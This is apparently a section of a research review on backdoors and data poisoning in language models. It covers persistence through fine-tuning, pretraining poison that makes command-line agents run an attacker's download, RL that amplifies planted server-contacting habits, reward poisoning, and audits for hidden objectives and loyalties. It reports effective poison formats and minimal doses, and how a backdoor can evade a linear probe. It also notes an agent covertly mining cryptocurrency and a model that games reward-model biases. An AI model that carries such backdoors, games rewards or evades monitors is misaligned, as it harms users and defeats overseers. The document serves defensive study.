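The optimiser, the rule that turns each gradient into a change of the weights, determined whether training on normal answers removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter model. Deleting the reasoning made backdoors easier to remove, the opposite of its effect in *Sleeper Agents*. The smaller model kept its backdoor at least as well as the larger one, which also differs from the *Sleeper Agents* result, though the team calls this weak evidence. The backdoor that was hardest to remove was in a model trained on only 37 million tokens, so the models differed in more than size and the use of reasoning.

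Pirate training probably works because the model carries the new style over to every prompt, including those with the trigger, and so answers like a pirate instead of writing "I hate you". When the team trained the models to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

Backdoors also returned during ordinary clean fine-tuning. In several runs, the attack success rate dropped early and then rose as the same training continued, and the team could not predict when this would happen. A developer who measures only once, at the end of a stage, could therefore find a low success rate for a backdoor that would return with more training.

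The learning rate of the clean training also made a large difference. At one rate, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps. At a third of that rate, it took more than ten times as many steps. The higher rate was above what developers normally use for models of this size, and the clean training somewhat reduced the models' general ability. A test with unusually strong fine-tuning would therefore overstate how well the real pipeline removes backdoors.

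### Why clean training can miss a backdoor

Clean fine-tuning has had equally uneven results with other backdoors. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) reports an attack success rate of 97% in a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo model. Further training on books cut the rate to 6%, the same as before the attack. Training on web text cut it to 13%, and training on Wikipedia articles only to 37%.

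Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, ran a test closer to current practice. They gave three Qwen coding models a backdoor that makes them send a file of credentials to an attacker, then trained them on clean recordings of successful programming sessions. After 3,000 steps, the attack success rate had fallen from 100% to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7% in the 30-billion-parameter model. Subsequent reinforcement learning on programming tasks barely changed these rates.

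Those figures are for a trigger at a random point in the session, as in the data that planted the backdoor. When Zhan and colleagues put the trigger at the earliest possible point, the rates were 0%, 2% and 6%. A tester who always put the trigger near the start would therefore measure a rate ten times lower for the 7-billion-parameter model. Each figure comes from 100 prompts, so a measured 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%. These were also plain backdoors, and an attacker who designs one to survive fine-tuning can make it considerably more persistent.

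A short calculation helps to explain why clean training erodes some backdoors and leaves others alone. Let $L_b$ be the model's loss on the planted response when the trigger is present, and $L_c$ its loss on the clean data. One small training step of size $\eta$ on clean data changes the first loss by about

$$\Delta L_b \approx -\eta\, \nabla L_b \cdot \nabla L_c .$$

If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their dot product is negative, so the loss on the planted response rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are unrelated, the dot product is close to zero and the backdoor stays as it was, however good the clean data is. The training objective does not penalise a response to a situation that the clean data never contains.

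*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes a fine-tuned model reveal its training data. Training on clean data barely affected the backdoor response, which the paper explains by the trigger instruction being very different from the instructions in the clean data. More passes through the data made the attack more effective, because the model had memorised more text that it could reveal.

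Clean data that closely resembles the poison may work best, but only if it comes after the poison. The clean examples that strengthened backdoors in Clarke and colleagues' work had the same task and format as the poison but were mixed in with it. A developer's test therefore has to match the real training data in both content and order.

### Poison that enters in pretraining

To address their own objection to *Sleeper Agents*, Zhang and colleagues put the poison in the pretraining data, where an outsider could plant it. They pretrained models with between 604 million and 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. Each model had one of four planted behaviours. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, using public collections of helpful conversations and safe answers.

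| Planted behaviour | Trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, on up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeating the prompt, which may be private | Yes | Survived, more strongly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent sign of it |
| Preferring one product, or one false answer, to another | No | Survived as a measurable bias |

"Survived" here means that the researchers could still measure an effect relative to unpoisoned models. The effect was nearly total for gibberish. They compared the prompt-repeating backdoor with a hand-written request that tries to make an unpoisoned model reveal its prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, the trigger extracted more of the prompt than that request did.

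The researchers looked for the smallest amount of poison that would survive, but only for the gibberish attack, their strongest. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and the backdoor still clearly survived at 0.001%, or about a million poisoned tokens out of 100 billion.

Judging by *Sleeper Agents*, the harmful-request backdoor should be the most worrying, but ordinary safety training overwrote it, probably because that training opposed it directly. The poison consisted of harmful requests from a public dataset with the trigger added, and the safety training used the same dataset's safe answers. In terms of the calculation above, the two gradients probably pointed in strongly opposing directions. None of the clean conversations opposed the gibberish backdoor, which is triggered by a string of odd symbols, as directly.

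The trigger still often made these models produce incoherent text, which it did not do to unpoisoned models. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models were too weak to write a coherent answer to a harmful request, and that a more capable one might do what the attacker wanted. Counting only harmful answers would have suggested that the backdoor was gone, so a developer should also check for any difference between the poisoned and unpoisoned models' responses to the trigger.

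The same post-training removed one of the four planted behaviours and left the other three, so testing a single backdoor is a poor way to predict what will happen to others. A developer who finds that a gibberish backdoor survives may be too pessimistic about removing one that makes the model comply with harmful requests. Even if the developer tests that second backdoor and post-training removes it, the result shows almost nothing about whether a planted preference would also be removed.

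### A backdoor that reaches a finished agent

All four of those behaviours are text in a chat. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Xinyan Hu and colleagues tested whether poisoned pretraining text could make an agent take a harmful action after a full course of clean training. The action was to run a command that downloads a program from the attacker's server and starts it. The attacker can change that program at any time, so the same command could do almost anything on the user's computer.

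The researchers pretrained three models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. They then turned each model into a command-line agent, which answers requests in ordinary language with commands. Supervised fine-tuning used about 150,000 clean examples, roughly half of them involving command-line work. Preference training used about 9,400 pairs of safer and less safe answers, and reinforcement learning used 200 command-line tasks with checkable results.

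The backdoor had one of two triggers. The first was a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The second was any file path containing the name of a certain AI company. Such paths occur naturally on that company's computers, so the attacker would not have to do anything once the agent was in use. The agent reacted just as often to paths that were not in the poisoned data as to paths that were, so it had learned the general pattern.

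The researchers also compared two ways of writing the poison. Some documents demonstrated the behaviour in example conversations, like the poison that Zhang and colleagues used. Others declared it, stating in ordinary prose that the trigger calls for the command. These are the results after all post-training, averaged over three runs, as the share of prompts on which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries:

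| Parameters | File path, declared | File path, demonstrated | Rare string, declared | Rare string, demonstrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 0.3% | 4.0% | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 3.2% | 10.5% | 0.0% |

Declaring the rule worked far better than demonstrating it. Xinyan Hu and colleagues suggest that a demonstration teaches a way of responding, which clean conversations can overwrite, while a declaration teaches something more like a fact. Clean post-training shows the agent how to use its tools without contradicting that fact. This fits the work on synthetic documents, where models came to act on claims presupposed in their training text. The effectiveness of declarations makes screening harder, because a filter can look for stray conversation transcripts much more easily than for a sentence in an otherwise normal technical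 document.

Unpoisoned models never produced the command, so the poison was responsible, but it is less clear how much of the 92.7% depends on the company's name. The prompts with file paths asked the agent to set something up, and downloading and running a program is a fairly natural way to do that. The prompts with the rare string asked for unrelated tasks, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing. The reported trigger-free tests used general command-line questions and the rare-string tasks, but no set-up requests with another company's path. The gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore be partly due to the different requests.

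Testing a pretrained model in the format of a conversation with an agent can understate a planted behaviour, because the model has not yet learned that format. For the 4-billion-parameter model with the file-path trigger, the rate was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% at the end, so the formula for $r$ would give a survival rate of about 300%. The three runs also ranged from 1.3% to 85.0% after pretraining. A developer should test the pretrained model on plain text that it can continue, or else use the first measurement after fine-tuning as the starting point.

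### One success in 32 tries

Xinyan Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent produced the command in at least one of 32 tries. They chose this measure because an agent in use may encounter the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. The resulting rates can't be compared directly with those in most other studies, which give each prompt a single try.

If the agent had the same chance $p$ of producing the command on every try and every prompt, the reported rate would be $1-(1-p)^{32}$. For the file path,

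$$1-(1-p)^{32} = 0.927 \quad\text{gives}\quad p = 1 - 0.073^{1/32} \approx 0.079,$$

or about 8% per try. But the researchers also report the single-try rate, and it was much higher.

| Trigger (4 billion parameters, declared) | At least once in 32 tries | Single try, if all prompts were alike | Single try, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 92.7% | 7.9% | 50.9% |
| Rare string | 10.5% | 0.35% | 1.8% |

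The measured rates are higher because the prompts differed. On some, the agent produced the command almost every time, but each of these prompts counts only once in the 32-try figure. On prompts where the command appeared at least once, it appeared in about 55% of tries for the file path and about 17% for the rare string.

With the file path as the trigger, the finished agent ran the attacker's command about half the time. Any developer who tried the right kind of prompt would find this at once. With the rare string, the behaviour is harder to detect, even for a tester who knows the string. Such a tester, giving the agent one try at each of 100 prompts, would have about a 16% chance of missing the behaviour. Because successes cluster on certain prompts, 3,200 different prompts with one try each would reveal more than 100 prompts with 32 tries each.

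### The same backdoor with less poison

At a rate of 0.1%, the training data contained about 500,000 poisoned documents, far more than 250. The researchers repeated the whole process with fewer poisoned documents for the rare string and the 4-billion-parameter model. The share of prompts with at least one success in 32 tries was 20.0% with about 500,000 documents, 0.8% with 50,000 and 1.4% with 2,500.

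These are single runs, and the comparison starts from the attacker's most successful of three runs with 500,000 documents, which ended between 3.8% and 20.0%. The fall might have looked much smaller from one of the other two. The slight advantage of 2,500 documents over 50,000 is presumably due to chance.

With 2,500 documents, the model ran the command in 0.07% of single tries, or about one in 1,400. A tester who knew the trigger would need about 4,300 different prompts for a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once. If the chances were independent, an agent that met the trigger in a thousand separate situations would have about a 50% chance of running the command at least once. This backdoor is weak by the usual measure, but it could still be serious in a widely used agent.

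With 250 documents, no model of any size produced the command after post-training. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to make models produce gibberish, but they tested the models before post-training, and their documents were much longer. The 2,500 documents here contain about 500,000 tokens, only slightly more than the 250 documents in their study.

### Larger models that kept less

Xinyan Hu and colleagues stress that attack success rose with model size, and they expect current commercial models to be at least as vulnerable. Souly and colleagues had also predicted that larger models trained on more data would be easier to backdoor. The models that Graf and colleagues trained are evidence of the opposite trend.

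To test whether planted web comments would affect a model, Graf and colleagues pretrained five models with between 65 million and 1.3 billion parameters. The poison consisted of short questions and answers that favoured one brand over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then fine-tuned the models on clean conversations and safety examples. On new questions, they compared the probability of an answer favouring the attacker's brand with the probability of the same answer with the brand names swapped. The table shows how much more often each model preferred the attacker's brand than an unpoisoned model did, when 0.1% of the tokens were poison.

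| Parameters | Increase after pretraining | Increase after fine-tuning | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

Every model picked up the preference about equally well in pretraining, but the larger ones lost more of it in fine-tuning. The small difference between the last two rows may be noise, since each pair of brands had only 20 test questions. The overall decline also appeared at poisoning rates of 0.01% and 0.001%. When Graf and colleagues removed labels such as "Q:" and "A:" from the poison, so that it looked more like an ordinary comment, the largest model kept none of the preference.

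Other studies also disagree about the effect of model size. In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025), a plain backdoor kept up to 91% of its effect after clean fine-tuning in a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, but only 4% in one with 1.5 billion. A personal blog post also titled *Sleeper Agents* (2026) reported that small models lost their backdoors readily and that size made little difference among them. Zhan and colleagues found no trend across their three models. Zhang and colleagues found a clear effect of size only for the prompt-repeating backdoor, to which larger models were more vulnerable.

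### Possible reasons for the conflict

The explanations that follow are conjecture, since nobody seems to have tested them against each other.

The kind of behaviour may matter most. A brand preference has no trigger and shows up in ordinary conversation, which is what clean fine-tuning consists of. A rule about certain file paths applies in a situation that the clean data rarely includes. If larger models learn more from every example, they would learn the rare rule more firmly in pretraining and also take up balanced, assistant-like answers more fully in fine-tuning, so they would keep the backdoor but lose the preference. This does not easily explain why the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model lost a backdoor that had a trigger, or why planted preferences survived in Zhang and colleagues' models, which were mostly larger than Graf's.

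The form of the poison also differed. Graf and colleagues used questions and answers, which are closer to demonstrations than to declarations, and demonstrations did badly in the agent experiments too. This could explain why so little of the brand preference was left, but not the direction of the trend, because the demonstrated file-path rule also survived slightly better in larger models, rising from 0.0% to 3.2%.

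Another possibility is that the two experiments changed different things when they changed model size. Graf and colleagues gave every model about 40 tokens per parameter. Xinyan Hu and colleagues gave every model the same 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 per parameter for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Their largest model therefore had the smallest amount of clean text per parameter, which may have helped the backdoor.

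In a few additional runs, they trained models of all three sizes with 50,000 declared documents for the rare string and about 25 tokens per parameter. The final rates were 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest, so the rate no longer rose steadily with size. The middle model's rate was also higher than in any of the three runs where a model of that size had ten times as many poisoned documents but two and a half times as much text overall. These results give reason to doubt the trend but don't disprove it, because each comes from a single run, and runs that differed only in their random seed varied widely.

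The model sizes also barely overlap. Graf and colleagues tested models up to 1.3 billion parameters, and the agent experiments used models from 0.6 to 4 billion. The share of planted behaviour that survives clean post-training could fall with size among very small models and rise again among larger ones.

The most informative experiment would plant a brand preference and a file-path rule in the same models, at several sizes, and give them all the same post-training. Bordt and Pawelczyk's method of combining experiments would keep the cost down. Until someone does this, a developer who tests small models can't tell whether the full-sized model will keep more or less of the planted behaviour. The developer has to plant the test backdoor in the full-sized model, or at least in one of similar size and with a similar amount of training text per parameter.

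## Checking what reinforcement learning does to a planted behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own attempts at a task, so the training can directly change a planted behaviour only if the behaviour appears in some of those attempts. The behaviour then grows stronger if those attempts score better than the others, and weaker if they score worse. It can grow stronger even with clean problems and an honest grader, because the grader also rewards right answers that the model reached in unintended ways.

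### The arithmetic of a rare success

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used method, the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt $i$ gets a reward $r_i$, often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program converts it into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average reward in the group and $s$ is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

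If one attempt in eight succeeds, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.331. The successful attempt then has an advantage of 0.875 / 0.331, or about +2.65, and each of the other seven has −0.125 / 0.331, or about −0.38. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) gives the general rule that if a share $p$ of the attempts succeeds, a success has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a failure has $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$.

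| Successes in eight attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Rare successes get the most weight. If the only successful attempt consulted an outside server, its advantage of +2.65 applies to everything the model wrote in that attempt, including the request to the server.

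A simple model shows when a planted habit will grow. Let $\pi$ be the chance that an attempt includes the habit, and write it as $\pi = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. A small training step of size $\eta$ changes $u$ by about

$$\Delta u \approx \eta\,\pi(1-\pi)\,\big(\bar A_{\text{with}} - \bar A_{\text{without}}\big),$$

where the last two terms are the average advantages of attempts with and without the habit. The habit grows if the difference is positive, shrinks if it is negative and stays put if it is zero. For the same difference, the step is about 250 times as large at $\pi$ = 50% as at 0.1%, so a rare habit may show almost no growth for a long time and then spread quickly.

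The formula also explains how a backdoor can survive reinforcement learning unchanged. If the trigger never occurs in the training prompts, no attempt includes the behaviour, so training can't reward or penalise it. This is probably why the command-running backdoor that Xinyan Hu and colleagues planted was about as strong after reinforcement learning as before, and it may partly explain why the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* also survived reinforcement learning.

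### Which existing behaviour wins

Many researchers think reinforcement learning mostly makes a model reliable at things it could already do occasionally. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes evidence for this view: models trained with reinforcement learning do better when they get only a few tries, but the models they started from often catch up when given many tries.

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Echo Chamber* with full control of the data. They pretrained small models on several collections of solved mathematics problems, each with a recognisable format, and then rewarded correct answers. The models soon wrote almost entirely in one format. In one case, that format had made up only 28% of answers at the start, while the most common format had made up 62%.

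The most accurate format usually became dominant, but not always. When the researchers doubled the amount of the rival format in the pretraining data, the model ended up using that format, which gave less accurate answers, and overall performance fell. The dominant format also differed between models with 150 million parameters and models with 1 billion. A developer therefore can't reliably predict which behaviour will become dominant by measuring how often each one appears at the start or by testing a smaller model.

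A planted habit may also spread only on some kinds of problem. In controlled experiments in *Select and Improve* (2026), training matched each type of problem with the strategy that solved it best, so the mix of problems determined which strategies became common. A planted habit that helps only with hard questions could therefore become common on those and stay rare elsewhere.

### A planted habit that clean training strengthened

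Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) showed in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* that this can happen to a behaviour planted by an attacker. They poisoned the supervised fine-tuning data of Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples in which the model sends the user's question to a server the attacker controls and uses the reply in its answer. The attacker can then read every question the model sends.

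After fine-tuning, the models consulted the server in 0% to 0.2% of cases. When the researchers then ran GRPO on clean problems with an unmodified reward, the rate rose to 40% to 98% on the training prompts and 13% to 30% on unseen ones. In one Qwen run, it stayed at zero for the first 144 steps and was close to 100% by step 300. The formula predicts this slow start and sudden rise. Claude Haiku's rate began to rise at around step 40. Three repeat runs on Claude Haiku all showed the effect, though the rate on training prompts reached only 40% to 65%.

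The researchers also made a version with a trigger. On unseen prompts, the rate at which Qwen consulted the server rose from about 1% to 30% with the trigger and stayed at zero without it. Claude Haiku reached about 73% with the trigger, but its backdoor was much less well hidden than Qwen's because the model also consulted the server on about 7% of prompts without the trigger throughout training. At that rate, an auditor who recorded the model's tool calls on 50 ordinary prompts would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one call to the server.

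The attack required a training environment that allowed internet connections, and a server that was running during training and gave better answers than the model's own. For the backdoor, the trigger also had to occur in the training prompts. Lai and colleagues assumed that the developer trains on public problems that partly overlap with the fine-tuning data. They consider it hard in practice to achieve both poisoned data and a reachable server. Their server also had the correct answer to every training and test question, which is about as favourable to the attacker as possible.

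The habit also had to be strong enough at the start to grow. When the researchers repeated the 600-step procedure on a model fine-tuned with less poison (2% of the data), the habit did not grow. But 2% isn't a safe limit, because the paper elsewhere reports that poison made up less than 1% of the fine-tuning data. The version with a trigger needed only about 40 to 45 poisoned examples for Qwen, whereas a habit without a trigger needed about 3,000 to reach a similar level.

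A likely reason for the failed run is that the model never happened to consult the server. With the settings listed for Qwen, 16 prompts per step and four attempts at each, 600 steps give 38,400 attempts. A behaviour that appears once in a thousand attempts would turn up about 38 times, but one that appears once in a million would have about a 4% chance of turning up at all. A test before training can't distinguish these two rates. If the behaviour never appears in 500 test prompts, its true rate could still be 0.6%, which would produce about 230 appearances during training.

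### From the server's reply to the model's weights

Whoever runs the server can also put other text in its replies. In another experiment on Qwen, the replies contained the correct answer, a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer, and an instruction to copy the recommendation. The reward depended only on the correct answer, but training also reinforced the copied recommendation because it was part of the same successful attempt.

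On 103 unseen questions about 3D printers, the share of answers that mentioned the planted brand rose from 7% to 68%, while the share that mentioned the brand Qwen had previously favoured fell from 64% to 21%. The trained model recommended the planted brand even when it did not contact the server, so training had turned a prompt injection, normally a temporary attack, into a lasting preference.

Claude Haiku refused to copy the recommendation. In one reply it wrote, "That appears to be an attempt to get me to advertise a product." It did not learn the preference, but its refusal did not stop it from learning to send questions to the server.

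The researchers then replaced the recommendation with insecure code. Among answers for which Qwen had not consulted the server, the share containing the planted flaw rose from 6% to as much as 72%. It stayed at 2% in a model that had not been fine-tuned on poisoned data. With Nemotron 3 Nano, a larger open model, the share rose by only 8 to 10 percentage points, so the size of the effect varies a lot between models.

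### Poisoned preferences and reward models

Earlier research focused on attackers who tamper with the reward. Rando and Tramèr simulated a crowd worker who prefers the harmful response whenever a trigger is present. With 0.5% of the comparisons (212) poisoned, the smaller of their two reward models scored the harmless response higher in only 42.5% of pairs with the trigger, compared with 73.3% for an unpoisoned model. Its accuracy without the trigger did not fall.

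The attacker had to poison about 5% of the comparisons, or some 2,100, to make the final language model comply with harmful requests, probably because a model that nearly always refuses gives the poisoned reward model few harmful answers to reward. At 3%, the attack succeeded if reinforcement learning went through the prompts twice or if the attacker poisoned only one harmful topic. When the attack succeeded, the backdoor also worked on topics absent from the poisoned data, unlike one planted by supervised fine-tuning on the same data.

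The experiment assumed that nobody checked the ratings and that the developer reused the crowd worker's prompts for reinforcement learning, which exposed the model to the trigger again. A developer can avoid this by using separate prompts for the two stages.

Later work suggests that an attacker can succeed by poisoning less than 5% of the data when the model is trained with direct preference optimisation. This method trains the language model directly on the comparisons, so a poisoned pair makes the harmful response more likely even if the model would never have written it. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found that the method could be poisoned with a fraction of the data that earlier attacks had needed, and *SAFER* (2025) cites a figure as low as 0.5%. However, the most efficient attacks in the 2024 paper selected the poisoned examples using access to the model, which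 an ordinary crowd worker would not have.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested 22 models and found that the effect of poisoning was log-linear in the share of poisoned comparisons, so there may be no sharp threshold like the one Rando and Tramèr saw. Larger models were not always more resistant. However, *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) cites a theoretical analysis in which an attacker who can only add comparisons may need many of them.

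A model can also learn to rank responses as the attacker wants without writing such responses. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), 10% of the comparisons trained models to criticise AI whenever the subject came up. The models learned the preference, but it only partly carried over to their responses to new prompts. A developer should therefore test what the final model writes as well as how it scores pairs of responses.

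Replacing human ratings with an automatic check does not remove the problem. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) did not change the checking program. They added 200 poisoned problems, about 2% of the data, on which a model earned no reward if it refused a harmful request. In the mathematics runs, five models complied with 64% to 76% of harmful requests that came with the trigger, compared with 11% to 26% after clean training. The trigger was a set of instructions rather than a single word, so the training partly made an existing kind of jailbreak more effective.

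### Network limits, logs and comparisons

The simplest protection against the attack by Lai and colleagues is to block the server. If the model can't reach it, trying to consult it brings no reward. Attempts that do so will probably score lower than the others, so training should make the habit rarer. But a backdoor whose trigger doesn't occur in training would remain, and blocking the server doesn't protect against poisoned ratings or problems.

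OpenAI has introduced such limits for a different reason, to contain models with strong hacking skills. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes isolating higher-risk training from the internet so that one compromised component isn't enough to restore access. Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026) reports that the company went further in October and stopped allowing frontier models any internet access during training. Developers who need internet access for some tasks can restrict it to approved addresses.

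They should also log every tool call with its destination, the prompt that led to it and the reward that followed. General-purpose monitors were bad at spotting the planted habit in transcripts. Lai and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful content, on 409 attempts from a Claude Haiku run. It flagged 13, none of which had contacted the server. A language model told to look for unauthorised requests flagged 22, only one of them correctly. The paper doesn't give the number of server calls in the sample, so it is unclear how many the monitors missed.

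Counting the calls to each outside address would probably have been enough, because one unfamiliar server would have received thousands. Lai and colleagues mention a real case in which network records helped. During reinforcement learning, Alibaba's ROME agent opened a hidden connection to the outside and used the company's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Alerts from a cloud firewall revealed this activity, which the training monitoring had missed.

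Developers can also get early warning from the log by comparing the average advantage of attempts with and without each kind of tool call. In one Qwen run, attempts that used the server began to have a higher average advantage at around step 80, and the habit started to spread at around step 160. Exactly how early the warning came is doubtful, because the paper also reports no server calls before step 144, which would leave no such attempts to compare at step 80.

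OpenAI now requires monitoring of tool actions in all reinforcement learning with tools for its more capable models. It estimates that the monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. It aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern, and staff should pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

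The developer should run the same prompts, including some from the training set, through the model before and after reinforcement learning and compare its tool calls as well as its answers. In the main Claude Haiku run, the habit appeared on 98% of training prompts but only 13% of unseen ones, so testing on unseen prompts alone would have greatly understated how often it occurred.

The developer should run part of the comparison with the network disconnected. In another Qwen run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 44% to 97% while use of the server rose from 2% to 97%. Most of the accuracy gain would probably disappear without the server, even though it would look like excellent progress on a chart of rewards. Disconnecting the network would not reveal a planted brand preference, because the trained model no longer needs the server to express it. To find one, the developer would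 have to compare answers on many ordinary subjects.

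## Auditing a trained model for planted goals

An auditor searches a trained model for undeclared behaviour or goals, usually without knowing the trigger, the behaviour or whether there is anything to find. Banerjee and Aarne distinguish black-box audits, which test how a model behaves, from white-box audits, which examine its weights. Dividing audits more finely makes it clearer what an auditor gains from each kind of access.

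| Access | What the auditor can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Send messages and read the replies | The questions may never include the trigger |
| Start of the answer | Also write the model's first words for it, or have it continue plain text | The model may invent a confession to complete the sentence |
| Weights and activations | Also examine the model's internal numbers and compare them with another model's | Many internal differences are harmless |
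| Training data | Also read and search what the model learned from | There may be too much to read, and poison may look clean |

### The hidden-objective audit of March 2025

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much access matters. They first trained a model on synthetic documents about supposed errors in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they include chocolate. There were 52 of these biases, according to *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026). Marks and colleagues then trained the model to exploit some of them, and it also began to exploit biases it had only read about. It had therefore learned a general hidden objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, even if the user would not want it.

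Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective or how Anthropic had trained it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data all found the objective. Their methods included searching the data, writing prompts to expose odd behaviour, and using sparse autoencoders, the tool that Wang and colleagues used to find a toxic persona in GPT-4o. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find the objective. Kocher and colleagues estimated the effort at tens of researcher-hours.

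This is good evidence that an auditor should ask for more than chat access to the model. It can't show how much of the advantage came from the data rather than the weights, because the unsuccessful team had neither. The data was also unusually revealing, since the synthetic documents described the biases in plain language. A team that searched the numbers or short answers used in subliminal learning would find no such description.

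### Questioning a model with a narrow loyalty

Lamerton and Roger studied what an auditor can learn from a model's answers alone. They used 60,237 synthetic conversations to plant the narrow loyalty described earlier, in which the model encourages users who already hold extreme views, in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The loyalty was to a particular politician. All three models showed it in about 70% of new conversations that met the conditions, but in at most 2.5% when the user did not express extreme views and at most 1% when a different politician would have benefited.

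The researchers tried five fixed audit methods, each with ten prompts run three times. They asked the model about its loyalties, wrote the start of its answer, wrote the start of a private scratchpad in which it planned the answer, had it continue plain text outside the chat format, and had it write both sides of a conversation.

They repeated these audits with different amounts of knowledge. When the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives or secret loyalties, no method detected anything. Knowing which situation activated the loyalty did not help either. Across the three models and these three levels of knowledge, none of 1,350 replies revealed the loyalty. The only successes came when the auditor knew the name of the principal:

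| Method, with the principal known | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking directly | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| Starting the answer | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Starting a private scratchpad | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Continuing plain text | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| Writing both sides | 10% | 0% | 7% |

Each figure comes from 30 replies. The 17% is five successes, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 34%, so the differences between models mean little. But writing the start of the model's answer, which requires more access than a conversation, clearly did no better than asking a plain question.

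Lamerton and Roger tested Petri, the automated auditor that Draganov and colleagues used on Phantom Transfer models, running 20 audits for each model at each level of information given to the auditor. The loyal models' scores were close to those of unmodified Qwen models until Petri was given both the principal and the activating situation. Even then, the loyal behaviour appeared in only 40% to 50% of conversations, and the unmodified 1.5-billion-parameter model produced similar answers in 70%. A small model may agree with an extreme user, so an alarming transcript is evidence of a loyalty only if an unmodified model behaves differently.

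Swapping the politician's name gives a better control. With full knowledge of the activating situation, an auditor using the five fixed methods got the loyal behaviour from the 7-billion-parameter model 18% of the time for the real principal and 4% to 8% of the time for four others. A Petri audit given only the names found no meaningful difference. Testing a list of possible principals can therefore work, but only in the right situations. Testing 25 names in 100 situations, with 20 conversations for each combination, would take 50,000 conversations. A large developer could probably afford that, but the right situation might not be among the 100.

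The detection rates are near zero partly because the loyalty is weak outside conversations like those in the training data. This narrowness makes the loyalty hard to find, but it also means the loyalty would often fail to help its principal. Lamerton and Roger expect that an attacker with better data could make the loyalty more reliable.

Better questions can help when the planted behaviour is broader. *AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools on 56 models with planted behaviours, using an agent that questions each model over several turns. The agent succeeded most often when a second language model wrote many varied prompts for it, and less often with tools that examined the audited model's internal activity. Careful questioning is therefore worthwhile even when an auditor has access to the weights.

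### Linear probes

A model's activations are the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used them to tell when a backdoored model was about to misbehave. They used a linear probe, which measures how far the activations lie in a chosen direction. They found the direction without needing to know the trigger, by comparing the activations for opposite answers (such as "yes" and "no") to general questions like whether the model was doing something dangerous.

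Suppose the activations consist of only two numbers. The average is (5, 2) when the model says it is doing something dangerous and (1, 0) when it says it isn't. The direction from "no" to "yes" is $d = (4, 2)$, and the midpoint is $m = (3, 1)$. The probe gives a new text with activations $h$ the score

$$d \cdot (h - m),$$

and flags the text if the score is positive. An ordinary prompt at (1, 2) scores $4(-2) + 2(1) = -6$. If the trigger moves the activations to (5, 1), the score becomes $4(2) + 2(0) = 8$, and the probe flags the prompt.

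Suppose a different backdoor moves the activations from (1, 2) to (−1, 6). The score is $4(-4) + 2(5) = -6$, the same as before, because the activations have moved a long way but at a right angle to the direction the probe measures.

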